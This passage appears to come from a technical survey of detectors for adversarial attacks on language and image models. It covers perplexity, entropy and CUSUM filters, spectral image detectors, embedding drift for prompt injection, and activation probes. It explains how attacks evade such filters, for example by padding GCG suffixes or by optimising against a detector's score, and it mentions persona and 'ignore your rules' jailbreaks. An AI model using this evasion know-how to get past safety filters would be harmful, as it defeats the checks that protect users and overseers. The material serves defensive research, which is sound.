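An attacker can also keep a GCG suffix and evade a filter that checks average perplexity. Kim and colleagues showed this with a test that needs no harmful content. A reply counts as "unsafe" if it contains the word "purple", so it is clear whether an attack worked. They trained three small chat models never to use the word. The models always avoided it on ordinary questions, such as what colour red and blue make, but GCG suffixes aimed at a reply starting with "Purple" nearly always made them use it.

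The researchers then added a filter based on the perplexity of the whole prompt. The table shows how often the combined defence kept "purple" out of the reply.

| Model | Plain GCG suffix | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 24.2% |

The adaptive attack diluted the suffix with simple, predictable prose. Adding 400 tokens with an average loss of 1 to the 100-token prompt in the earlier example would lower its perplexity from 67 to about 5, below that of the request alone. Nearly all the adaptive prompts in the experiment had a lower perplexity than any of the natural prompts.

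Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack, which seems too strong. If the attacks all have perplexity below the natural range, a filter could reject prompts for being too predictable, at least until the attacker used less padding to bring the perplexity within that range. The gibberish suffix was also still in the prompt, so a window over it would have given roughly the same score as before, but the test did not include one. Windowed detection worked on most models against the SAA suffixes that Tehabsim and colleagues tested. The "purple" result therefore shows that an average over the whole prompt is a poor way to detect a GCG suffix, not that the suffix can be made to look ordinary.

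The same experiments suggest that safety training can make GCG's trace larger by forcing it to use longer suffixes. Longer gibberish is easier to detect, however the defender averages perplexity. A 20-token suffix was enough to break the original LLaMA model. After the model was trained not to output "purple", GCG needed at least 100 tokens, and after further training on examples of adversarial suffixes it needed 300.

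### Attacks that a language model writes

An optimiser can produce fluent text without a fluency term in its objective when a language model proposes the candidates. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on question-answering systems that search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. The attacker slips one document into the collection, and the system responds with pleasant, relevant prose that never answers the question.

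A language model writes candidate passages for the document, and another model scores how informative the resulting answers are. An evolutionary search, which uses no gradients, then revises and recombines the passages whose answers come closest to the intended level of vagueness. The attack succeeded at least 79% of the time on every combination of dataset and open model in the main tests.

The researchers then used Llama-2-7B to compare the perplexity of these documents with that of the genuine documents that the system retrieved.

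| Questions | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA (facts combined from several documents) | 0.760 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.197 |

On general questions, perplexity was barely better than guessing at telling planted documents from genuine ones. On HotpotQA it separated them to some extent, but Zhang and colleagues report that any practical threshold would flag many genuine documents. The finance AUROC was 0.197, which means that the planted documents were usually *more* predictable than the genuine ones.

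A defender could reverse the rule for finance and flag low perplexity, which would give an AUROC of 0.803, but the reversed rule would score only 0.240 on HotpotQA. It would also tend to flag any text written by a language model, including a lot of harmless text. It probably detects the smooth style of the model that wrote the passages, which would be a trace of the optimiser's writing tool and not of the attack's purpose.

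### Watching entropy for a lasting change

Alshaalan and Rodrigues presented their detector at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as an answer to fluent suffixes. The uncertainty that it tracks is the entropy of the model's prediction for each token:

H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Loss depends on which token comes next, while entropy depends only on the model's predicted distribution. An attacker who always picks a probable token therefore keeps the loss low, but the entropy may still be high.

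Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that high entropy gives an attacker more plausible tokens to optimise over. If 20 tokens are equally likely at some position, the entropy is 3.0, and the attacker can choose whichever helps most without making the text odd. If one token has a probability of 99%, the entropy is close to zero, and any other choice has a loss of at least 4.6. A search for a fluent suffix should therefore tend towards text where many next words are plausible.

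The detector works as follows:

1. It records the entropy at every token as the model reads the prompt. The model computes the necessary probabilities anyway, so this costs almost nothing.
2. It sets a baseline from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions that precede every user message. The baseline consists of the median entropy there and a measure of the typical distance from that median. Medians are useful because a few extreme tokens hardly move them.
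3. It converts each entropy in the user's message to a standardised value Z_t, by subtracting the median and dividing by the typical distance. Ordinary text should give values that fluctuate around zero.
4. It keeps a running sum, W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k), and raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h. The constant k, called the slack, is zero in the main experiments.
5. After an alarm, it goes back to the last point at which the sum was zero and takes the next token as the start of the suffix.

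The running sum, known as CUSUM, is a standard tool for detecting when a process has shifted. The invented example below has five tokens of an ordinary request followed by five of a suffix.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z_t | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| W_t | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

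With a threshold of 4, the detector raises the alarm at token 10. The sum was last zero at token 4, so the detector places the start of the suffix at token 5, one token too early. Several moderately high values in a row trigger the alarm, though none is remarkable on its own. In the request, lower values kept cancelling out the high ones.

### How well the entropy detector performs

For each of six chat models, the benchmark contains 1,012 attack prompts: 312 from AdvPrompter, 200 each from GCG, Zhu's AutoDAN and a genetic method called AutoDAN-HGA, and 100 from BEAST. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts, half of them questions in many languages and half general instructions. They chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of three of the fluent attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity was bound to fail as a detector. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51.

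The table compares the entropy detector with the best of five window lengths for each model. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that flags everything scores 0.67 when half of the prompts are attacks.

| Model | Windowed perplexity: F1 | AUROC | Entropy detector: F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
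| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The entropy detector clearly outperforms windowed perplexity on the Llama models and the larger Qwen model. On Vicuna-7B the two are level on F1, and windowed perplexity has the better AUROC. When the researchers replaced the harmless prompts with ones of higher perplexity than the attacks, the entropy detector's average lead in F1 grew from 0.04 to 0.08, because windowed perplexity produced more false alarms. Raising the slack k from 0 to 0.5 lowered the entropy detector's F1 on Vicuna-7B to 0.71, below that of windowed perplexity.

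On Llama-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that set off the detector were attacks in which the alarm fell inside the suffix. The other 20.4% were harmless prompts, and no alarm fell in the request before a suffix. For windowed perplexity, the share with alarms only inside the suffix was between 17% and 46%. Part of that gap arises because a 20-token window often straddles the start of the suffix, and the comparison counts such alarms separately.

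If about 80% of alarms are correct and F1 is 0.82, the detector must be flagging roughly 85% of attacks and 22% of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, but a service could not turn away a fifth of its users' questions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector instead to select which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a slower model that checks for unsafe content. In a simulated stream of 17,297 prompts, this cut calls to Llama Guard by up to 42%, with about the same F1 as the combined system at its best setting.

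### Accumulation matters more than entropy

One experiment on Llama-2-7B separates the effects of the detector's two components, the entropy signal and the running sum. The researchers applied both the running sum and a one-token window to entropy and to ordinary token loss, which is used to calculate perplexity.

| | Token loss: F1 | AUROC | Entropy: F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.818 | 0.878 |
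| One-token window | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.706 |

Replacing the window with a running sum raises the F1 by 0.12 to 0.14, whether the detector uses loss or entropy. So even these fluent suffixes contain some improbable tokens, too thinly spread for an average or a short window to detect. Replacing loss with entropy lowers the F1, so the best of the four detectors is a running sum of loss, the signal that perplexity is based on. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because it lets them take the baseline from the system prompt, which they say loss does not.

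The researchers also tested whether a threshold carries over to a new kind of attack by setting it on all families but one and trying it on the family left out. With the standard slack and all five families, the entropy detector lost its advantage, with a mean F1 of 0.47 against 0.48 for windowed perplexity. The comparison slightly favours windowed perplexity, because the researchers used the best window length for each test.

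The fall in F1 from about 0.82 to 0.47 overstates the loss of accuracy, because each test compared a single family of 100 to 312 attacks with the harmless prompts, which gives false alarms more weight. A detector that flags 85% of 200 attacks and 22% of 1,012 harmless prompts has an F1 of about 0.57, even though it is no less accurate than before. With a more sensitive slack setting, the AUROC in these tests stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, which suggests that the ranking of prompts carries over better than the threshold.

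The evaluation doesn't rule out two other explanations. The harmless prompts contain only a request, whereas every attack continues after the request. Text may simply be harder to predict once a request is complete, in which case adding harmless text would raise the entropy too. Requests followed by harmless, unrelated text would have been a useful control. The researchers also matched the two groups by perplexity but not by length, and the peak of a running sum tends to be higher in a longer text.

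Alshaalan and Rodrigues's main experiments include no attack aimed at the entropy detector, although some of the GCG suffixes were also optimised to evade Llama Guard. The AUROC of 0.88 therefore applies only to static attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may try to write suffixes that keep the shift in entropy small, but whether a suffix can succeed without raising entropy remains untested. Their detector uses only the model's final predictions, unlike methods that follow entropy from layer to layer inside the network.

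### The optimiser's share and the objective's

The cleanest way to tell whether a trace comes from the objective or the search method is to change one and hold the other fixed. Liu and colleagues held the objective fixed in their work on groups of AI models that debate a question and then decide together. They used GCG and then the genetic version of AutoDAN to try to make one of the models label a harmful prompt as "Safe", and measured the perplexity of the prompts that each method produced for Llama 2. Most of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 6,000. The AutoDAN prompts were between 12 and 270, within the range of AdvBench requests with no attack added. The lower perplexity did not necessarily weaken the attack. Against a pair of Qwen2 models, GCG succeeded 98.6% of the time and AutoDAN succeeded every time.

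Zou and colleagues used GCG with the target "Sure, here is", Liu and colleagues with "Safe" and Kim and colleagues with "Purple". In each case, the suffixes were improbable enough for a perplexity filter to detect. High perplexity therefore persists when the target changes, although it disappears when the search method changes. It is a trace of the optimiser, so a defender who detects it learns nothing about which reply the attacker wanted.

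The objective contributes to improbable text only by leaving out fluency. This omission leads to gibberish when the search draws on the whole vocabulary, as in GCG, but not when a language model writes the candidates, as in the attack by Zhang and colleagues.

The cause of the entropy rise is harder to identify. Entropy rises to some degree with all five attack families, quickly in GCG suffixes and more gradually in fluent ones. If this happens because a search needs positions with many plausible tokens, the rise would be a more general trace of the optimiser than high perplexity, since every search needs some freedom of choice. But it would not reveal the objective either, because that need would be the same for any target.

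The attacks do have a similar effect on the reply. When Li and Liu used Llama Guard 3 to check the models' answers instead of the prompts, it blocked between 52% and 56% of the answers, at about the same rate for GCG, random and fluent suffixes.

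## Statistical and frequency artefacts in images

Photographs have regularities that an attack can disrupt, as it can disrupt the grammar of text. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, because most surfaces change gradually. PGD's objective does not include this regularity, so an attacked image may contain pixel patterns that cameras rarely produce. These patterns are often too faint to see, and many researchers have looked for them with the Fourier transform.

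### Images as sums of waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each consisting of parallel light and dark stripes. Broad stripes have a low frequency and describe large shapes and gradual shading. Narrow stripes have a high frequency and describe edges and fine texture. For an image X of N × N pixels, the transform gives each wave a coefficient

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) exp(−2πi(lm + kn)/N), summed over all pixels (m, n),

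where l and k set the wave's frequency along the two sides of the image. Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of the wave, and its phase determines where the stripes fall.

Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. At each step, the usual form of PGD moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the signs vary irregularly from pixel to pixel, the energy of the change spreads over all frequencies. It is tiny compared with the photograph's energy at low frequencies, but can stand out at high frequencies.

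In the example below, two changes to a row of four pixels each alter every pixel by 2. The columns on the right give the magnitudes of the waves.

| | Pixel values | Frequency 0 (sum) | Slow wave | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 100, 110, 120, 110 | 440 | 20 | 0 |
| Alternating change | 102, 108, 122, 108 | 440 | 20 | 8 |
| Smooth change | 98, 108, 122, 112 | 440 | 24.3 | 0 |

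The alternating change adds a high-frequency wave that the original did not have. The smooth change is just as large but only strengthens an existing wave, so it could easily pass for ordinary variation in brightness. Whether an attack leaves a trace in the spectrum therefore depends on which patterns the gradient tends to produce.

### SpectralDefense

In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) tested whether a simple classifier could find such a trace. They attacked a standard network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32 × 32-pixel colour images. They kept only the successful attacks and paired each with its original image, which gave about 8,000 pairs for CIFAR-10. The detector transforms each colour channel separately and passes all the magnitudes to a logistic regression, which weighs them to estimate the probability of an attack.

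PGD, its forerunner BIM and the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) keep the change to each pixel within a fixed limit, here 3% of the brightness range. The other two of the five attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest point at which its label changes and stops there, while the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack includes the size of the change in the quantity it minimises.

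| Attack | AUROC on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| BIM | 0.978 | 0.941 |
| PGD | 0.979 | 0.951 |
| DeepFool | 0.609 | 0.622 |
| C&W | 0.561 | 0.548 |

A second version that used phases instead of magnitudes scored between 50.5% and 52.8% on the five attacks, where guessing would score 50%.

All five attacks aim for a wrong label, so that goal alone can't explain the trace. The trace comes from the method the first three attacks use. Unlike the last two, they move pixels by the sign of the gradient and use a fixed limit, but the experiment does not show which difference matters more. A detector trained on any one of the first three also recognised the other two in that group, with AUROCs of at least 0.973. Other researchers use differences between perturbations to identify the attack algorithm, but this doesn't reveal which label the attacker wanted.

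To detect DeepFool and C&W, Harder and colleagues applied the transform to the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that its layers compute from the image. The detector that used phases reached AUROCs of 0.922 and 0.933 on CIFAR-10, and about 0.84 for both attacks on CIFAR-100. The signal grew with depth. For DeepFool, the AUROC using magnitudes rose from 0.621 at the image and first layer to 0.948 at the last layers. This is an effect trace, and it probably arises because DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image closer to the boundary between two classes than most ordinary pictures are.

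### Are adversarial changes high-frequency?

Some defences blur or compress images on the assumption that adversarial changes consist mainly of high frequencies. Harder and colleagues instead called these changes a mid-frequency issue. Their detector's AUROC against BIM was at least 0.98 when it used either middle quarter of the frequencies alone, compared with 0.538 for the lowest quarter and 0.590 for the highest.

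This conclusion depends on how they numbered the frequencies. In the formula above, the numbers for a 32-pixel picture run from 0 to 31, but number 16 is the fastest wave and number 31 is as slow as number 1. If their quarters follow this order, the two middle quarters contain the highest frequencies. That would also explain why the two outer quarters gave results similar to each other, as did the two middle ones.

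Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequencies that matter most in an adversarial perturbation depend on the dataset. They measured which frequencies in a PGD perturbation most affected a network's output. These were high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but low to middle ones on ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. The pattern persisted with a second network, with resized images and with a different limit on the perturbation's size.

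A possible explanation comes from a further experiment, in which Maiya and colleagues trained networks while hiding 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Networks trained on ImageNet evidently depend more on low frequencies, so an attack can gain more by changing them. The researchers think the belief that attacks are high-frequency spread because most early tests used CIFAR-10. They also point out that taking the sign of the gradient turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. An attack could therefore leave a high-frequency trace because of its update rule, even if the network is mainly sensitive to low frequencies.

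*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the frequencies of a perturbation also depend on which frequencies the model relies on. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. Four common attacks on these networks worked mostly through low and middle frequencies, even though the dataset had seemed to favour high ones.

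An attacker can also choose which frequencies to use. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted attacks on ImageNet classifiers to the lowest frequencies, in one setting to about the lowest 18%. They tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition, which all process the image before passing it to a network trained to resist attacks. Against these defences, the low-frequency attacks succeeded more often than unrestricted ones, and the processing added almost no protection. Against an undefended network, the restriction made attacks somewhat less effective.

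Low-frequency changes can be easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found them perceptible at the competition's limit of 16/255 per pixel, whereas Maiya and colleagues, who mostly used 4/255 for photographs, report that they were imperceptible. They may be harder to hide in attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP needed changes of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did with 2/255, and left visible waves in the image. An attacker might therefore easily avoid a high-frequency trace unless the limit on pixel changes is very tight.

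### Frequency-based detectors in 2025 and 2026

Nie and colleagues use this sensitivity to detect attacks. Their method removes the middle and high frequencies from an image and compares CLIP's embeddings before and after. If the cosine similarity is below 0.85, the method treats the image as attacked and tries to repair it. Ordinary images pass even with random noise of 4/255 added, while attacks of only 1/255 cause a sharp drop in similarity. The detector therefore responds to how much CLIP relies on fine detail, not just to how much of it the image contains.

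Against PGD at 1/255, the full method raised CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets from about 1% to 58.1%, compared with 63.6% for CLIP on unattacked images. Accuracy was only 3.7% against an attack that adjusts the colours of the whole image, because the misleading colours survive the filter. The colour attack dates from 2023, so nobody designed it to evade this defence. Its success shows that an optimised attack can work without depending on high frequencies.

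In *DE-FIVE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to detect images that carry jailbreaks or hidden instructions to chat models that accept pictures. Their Fourier score averages the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy with the evenness of the spectrum. On LLaVA-1.6, the score had an AUROC of 0.865 for hidden instructions and 0.873 for jailbreaks. The energy ratio alone reached only 0.667 and 0.650, so most of the signal came from evenness. Combining the Fourier score with one based on internal image embeddings raised both AUROCs to about 0.95, but the embedding score carried 80% to 90% of the weight.

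These were static tests, and the researchers chose the weights that performed best in them. The test for hidden instructions also had only 25 ordinary images, too few to measure a low false positive rate, since one false alarm would make the rate 4%.

Current detectors are built on different assumptions about whether attacks amplify or weaken an image's high frequencies. *FeatureLens* (2025) includes nine Fourier-spectrum features among the 51 it computes, on the grounds that attacks amplify high frequencies. Zhong and colleagues start from earlier evidence that attacks weaken them. Both assumptions could be right for particular networks and datasets, but a detector built on one may fail where the other holds.

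A detector can also fail when only the attacked network is new. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) examines networks that enlarge and sharpen images. The researchers trained their detector on attacks against two network designs and tested it on a third. The AUROC was 0.999, 0.936 or 0.564, depending on which design was left out of training. In the lowest-scoring case, the detector caught none of the attacks at its chosen threshold. The magnitude detector from SpectralDefense scored between 0.649 and 0.844 in the same tests.

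Other alterations can also change an image's statistics. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, compared three sources of evidence about attacks on a network that finds ships in satellite photographs. Features of the image, including its Fourier spectrum, contributed most to detection. Measurements of the model's processing helped with some attacks, and readings of the computer's memory, temperature and power use were largely uninformative. But the images they labelled adversarial included blurred, inverted and speckled pictures, which can be made without an optimiser. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, note that harmless rotation and scaling change an image's frequency content, so a frequency detector could wrongly flag routine editing as an attack.

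Some recent studies do test adaptive attacks. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes a defence that looks for image regions with unusually strong wavelets (short, localised waves). Its tests include an attack on the whole defended system, an attack on the region detector, and an attack that limits the adversarial pattern's contrast to keep the wavelets weak. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how strongly an image matches many general text prompts instead of analysing its frequencies. They also test adaptive attacks, and describe the signal as a useful complement to other evidence.

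### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows them

The case for adaptive tests rests largely on a 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner. They tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images. The test images came from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. All the attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker chose the wrong label in advance.

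They considered three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

The table gives results for the first two levels. Several detectors use principal components, the patterns that best describe the variation in a dataset, ranked by importance. "Larger changes" means larger than an attack needs when there is no detector.

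| Detector | Property it relies on | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Learned differences between images | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeded, with 10% larger changes |
| Separate detector network | Learned differences between images | Caught 98% on MNIST | Always succeeded, with about 10% larger changes |
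| Network reading inner layers | Patterns in activations | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with an FPR of 28% | Succeeded, with 34% larger changes |
| Principal components of the image | Too much weight on minor components | Worked on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| Classifier limited to the main components | Attacks' supposed need for minor components | Not tested | Needed smaller changes than against an ordinary convolutional network |
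| Principal components of inner layers | Unusual activations | First stage caught 56% on CIFAR-10, with an FPR of 40% | Not needed |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Different distributions | Found no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
| Density estimate in the last hidden layer | Distance from training images | Worked on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST, with changes nearly twice as large |
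| Random removal of parts of the network (dropout) | Unstable predictions | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time, with changes five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image | Labels that change after blurring | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeded, with no larger changes |

Against attackers with perfect knowledge, five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The changes to CIFAR-10 pictures were imperceptible in every case, but the largest changes to MNIST pictures were starting to become visible.

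The limited-knowledge attacker did nearly as well, so keeping the trained detector secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner gave this attacker a copy of the detector trained on different data, because an image that fools one network often fools another. Against the detector with an extra class, 98% of the attacks succeeded. Against dropout, 90% succeeded at first and 98% after the attacker made somewhat larger changes to the images.

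The study also explains how a detector can pick up a quirk of the data that looks like a basic property of attacks. On MNIST, adversarial images put far more weight on the minor principal components than ordinary images did. This happened because the digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks put small values there. The same test found no difference on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

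Carlini and Wagner's general method is to include the detector's score in the attack's objective. The attack then searches for an image that both fools the model and passes the detector. Its success depends heavily on how the attacker combines these two aims. In the first attempt against the dropout detector, 60% of the images were still caught because the combined objective guided the optimiser poorly. A better objective raised the attack's success rate to 98%.

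The same principle should apply to frequency detectors. The magnitude detector in SpectralDefense computes a weighted sum of wave strengths, which an optimiser could try to lower along with the classifier's loss. But Harder and colleagues left adaptive attacks as an open question, so their results do not show how much more difficult this would make the attack.

### "None known" and "none exists"

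Carlini and Wagner concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images". This claim covers the properties researchers had proposed by 2017. Each successful adaptive attack proves that A and P overlap for one detector, under the conditions of the test. Ten such results can't rule out an eleventh detector based on a property that every adversarial image must have.

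By definition, all adversarial images share the property that the model labels them wrongly. A detector that could always determine the right label could compare it with the model's answer and flag every attack, along with the model's ordinary mistakes. But such a detector would itself be a classifier that no attack could fool, and a defender who had one would not need the vulnerable model. A later theorem makes this link between detection and classification precise. It is still unknown whether all adversarial images share another property that a detector could measure more easily than it could determine the right label.

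## Embedding drift and internal activations in language models

Researchers have also looked for a property shared by attacks on language models. An attacker can word a prompt in countless ways, so many detectors now examine the vectors a model computes from it. If a prompt gets a model to treat a harmful request as harmless, some of these vectors may be unusual even when the text looks normal.

### Drift from a clean copy

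The simplest approach is to measure the embedding drift between two texts, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Two embeddings that point the same way have a drift of 0. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the drift is 0.2.

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses drift to detect prompt injections. These are instructions that an attacker hides in text a model will read during another task, such as an email it has to summarise. The method measures the drift between a suspect email and a clean version of it, and treats a large drift as a sign of an injection.

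The emails came from LLMail-Inject, a dataset from a public challenge to trick an AI email assistant. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite each email without the attack. They also generated pairs in which both texts were clean. They then trained four embedding models on a sample of the pairs to place the two texts in a clean pair close together and injected emails far from their clean versions. The method is therefore "zero-shot" only after this training.

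To set the threshold, they fitted two bell curves to the drift scores and looked for the point where the curves cross, while trying to keep false positives below 3%. The test set had 51,603 pairs, half of them with an injected email.

| Embedding model | Injected emails flagged | Clean pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 81.8% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.8% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.5% | 2.3% |
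| Qwen2 7B | 94.5% | 2.2% |

These figures are only approximate, because the paper's results don't fully agree. For Sentence-BERT, the detection rates for the five categories of injection range from 86.2% to 95.9%, which can't average 81.8%. The threshold procedure also aimed to flag about half of all pairs, which happened to be the true share of injections, but injections are presumably far rarer in a real inbox.

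A bigger problem is that a defender who receives an email has no clean version of it. Another model would have to find and remove the injection, which is most of the work of detection. GPT-3.5 did not do this reliably. In four of the paper's five published examples, the "clean" email still asks for a message to the attacker's address. The rewriting removed features such as fake system markers, rows of exclamation marks and scrambled words, so drift in those examples measures how the attacker presented the instruction, not the instruction itself.

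The contestants had adapted their emails to the challenge's own defences, but none of them was trying to keep embedding drift low. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might try this. Their results therefore come from static attacks and don't show whether an optimiser would leave the same trace.

*Get my drift?* (2024) describes a method that doesn't need the clean copy. The method records a model's activations after the model has read only the user's request, and again after it has also read the outside text. If the outside text contains a new instruction, the activations should change in a characteristic way. The defender can make both recordings because they already have the user's request. The method doesn't help when the user is the attacker, because the request is then part of the attack.

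### Tensor patterns and skipped layers

Other detectors compare a prompt with a collection of labelled examples. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, do this separately for each layer of a model. They stack the layer's activations into a tensor, a block of numbers with three dimensions: one for the prompts, one for the token positions and one for the activations at each position. They then approximate every number in the block as a sum of 20 products:

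X_ijk ≈ Σ a_ir b_jr c_kr, summed over r = 1 to 20.

Each r is a pattern that the method finds in the data. The number c_kr measures how much activation k contributes to the pattern, b_jr how strongly the pattern appears at token position j, and a_ir how strongly it appears in prompt i. The 20 values of a_ir therefore summarise the whole prompt at that layer, and a simple classifier uses them to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

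The classifier worked well on all eight models tested, often from the early layers onwards. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and three had further training to follow instructions. The seventh was an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The last was Mamba, which processes text without attention, the mechanism most language models use to pass information between tokens.

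Kadali and Papalexakis take this consistency as evidence that adversarial intent leaves a stable signature. But base models have no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome, so the classifier must be detecting something else in them, possibly just a style of writing. Most of the jailbreaks told the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules, which few harmless prompts do.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) illustrates this risk with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The paper's early-layer probe was mostly detecting the topic of the prompts. It separated two sets of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643.

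Kadali and Papalexakis also used their signal to interfere with attacks. They used each layer's activations to estimate how likely a prompt was to be a jailbreak, and made the model skip the layers with high estimates. They tested this on the abliterated Llama model with 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts.

| Parts skipped | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless prompts answered normally |
|---|---|---|
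| Whole layers | 78 | 94 |
| Attention only | 61 | 92 |

A jailbreak counted as blocked even if the output was garbled or cut short, so not all of the 78 blocked jailbreaks ended in a sensible refusal. The paper does not report how many of the 100 jailbreaks worked with every layer in place. Most of the 22 that still worked were persona prompts that repeated their instructions throughout.

The paper states that its data include no GCG or PAIR prompts, and it reports no adaptive attack. The claim in its title therefore holds, at most, for jailbreaks written by people who did not know about the detector.

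### Entropy from layer to layer

The entropy detector in the section on improbable text uses a model's final predictions. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) instead measures entropy at eight depths in the network. It uses a technique called the logit lens, which takes the activations at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally converts the last layer's activations into token probabilities. The result roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

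They found that a prompt's average entropy was an inconsistent signal across models, and that the trend in entropy from the first token to the last was more useful. Suppose the entropies at four successive tokens are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3. Two of the three steps go down, so the downward "monotonicity" is 2/3. Kendall's τ compares all six pairs of tokens instead of just neighbours. Entropy falls in five pairs and rises in one, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 ≈ −0.67.

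The table shows average AUROCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each model. The first two columns compare harmful prompts with ordinary harmless ones. The last uses harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests.

| Model | Monotonicity | Kendall's τ | Monotonicity, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.798 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.752 | 0.347 |
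| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.436 |

The signal was weaker at the last layer, especially in Gemma, where the AUROC for τ fell to 0.458. Harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but with rising entropy in Gemma, so a defender would have to determine the signal's direction for each model.

The AUROCs below 0.5 in the last column mean that the harmless lookalikes usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. Prompt length may contribute, since they note that it affects entropy.

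The harmful prompts that Nikolenko and colleagues call jailbreaks are plain requests from AdvBench and two similar collections, with no suffix, persona or other attack added. The results therefore can't show whether a jailbreak leaves a trace. The researchers leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

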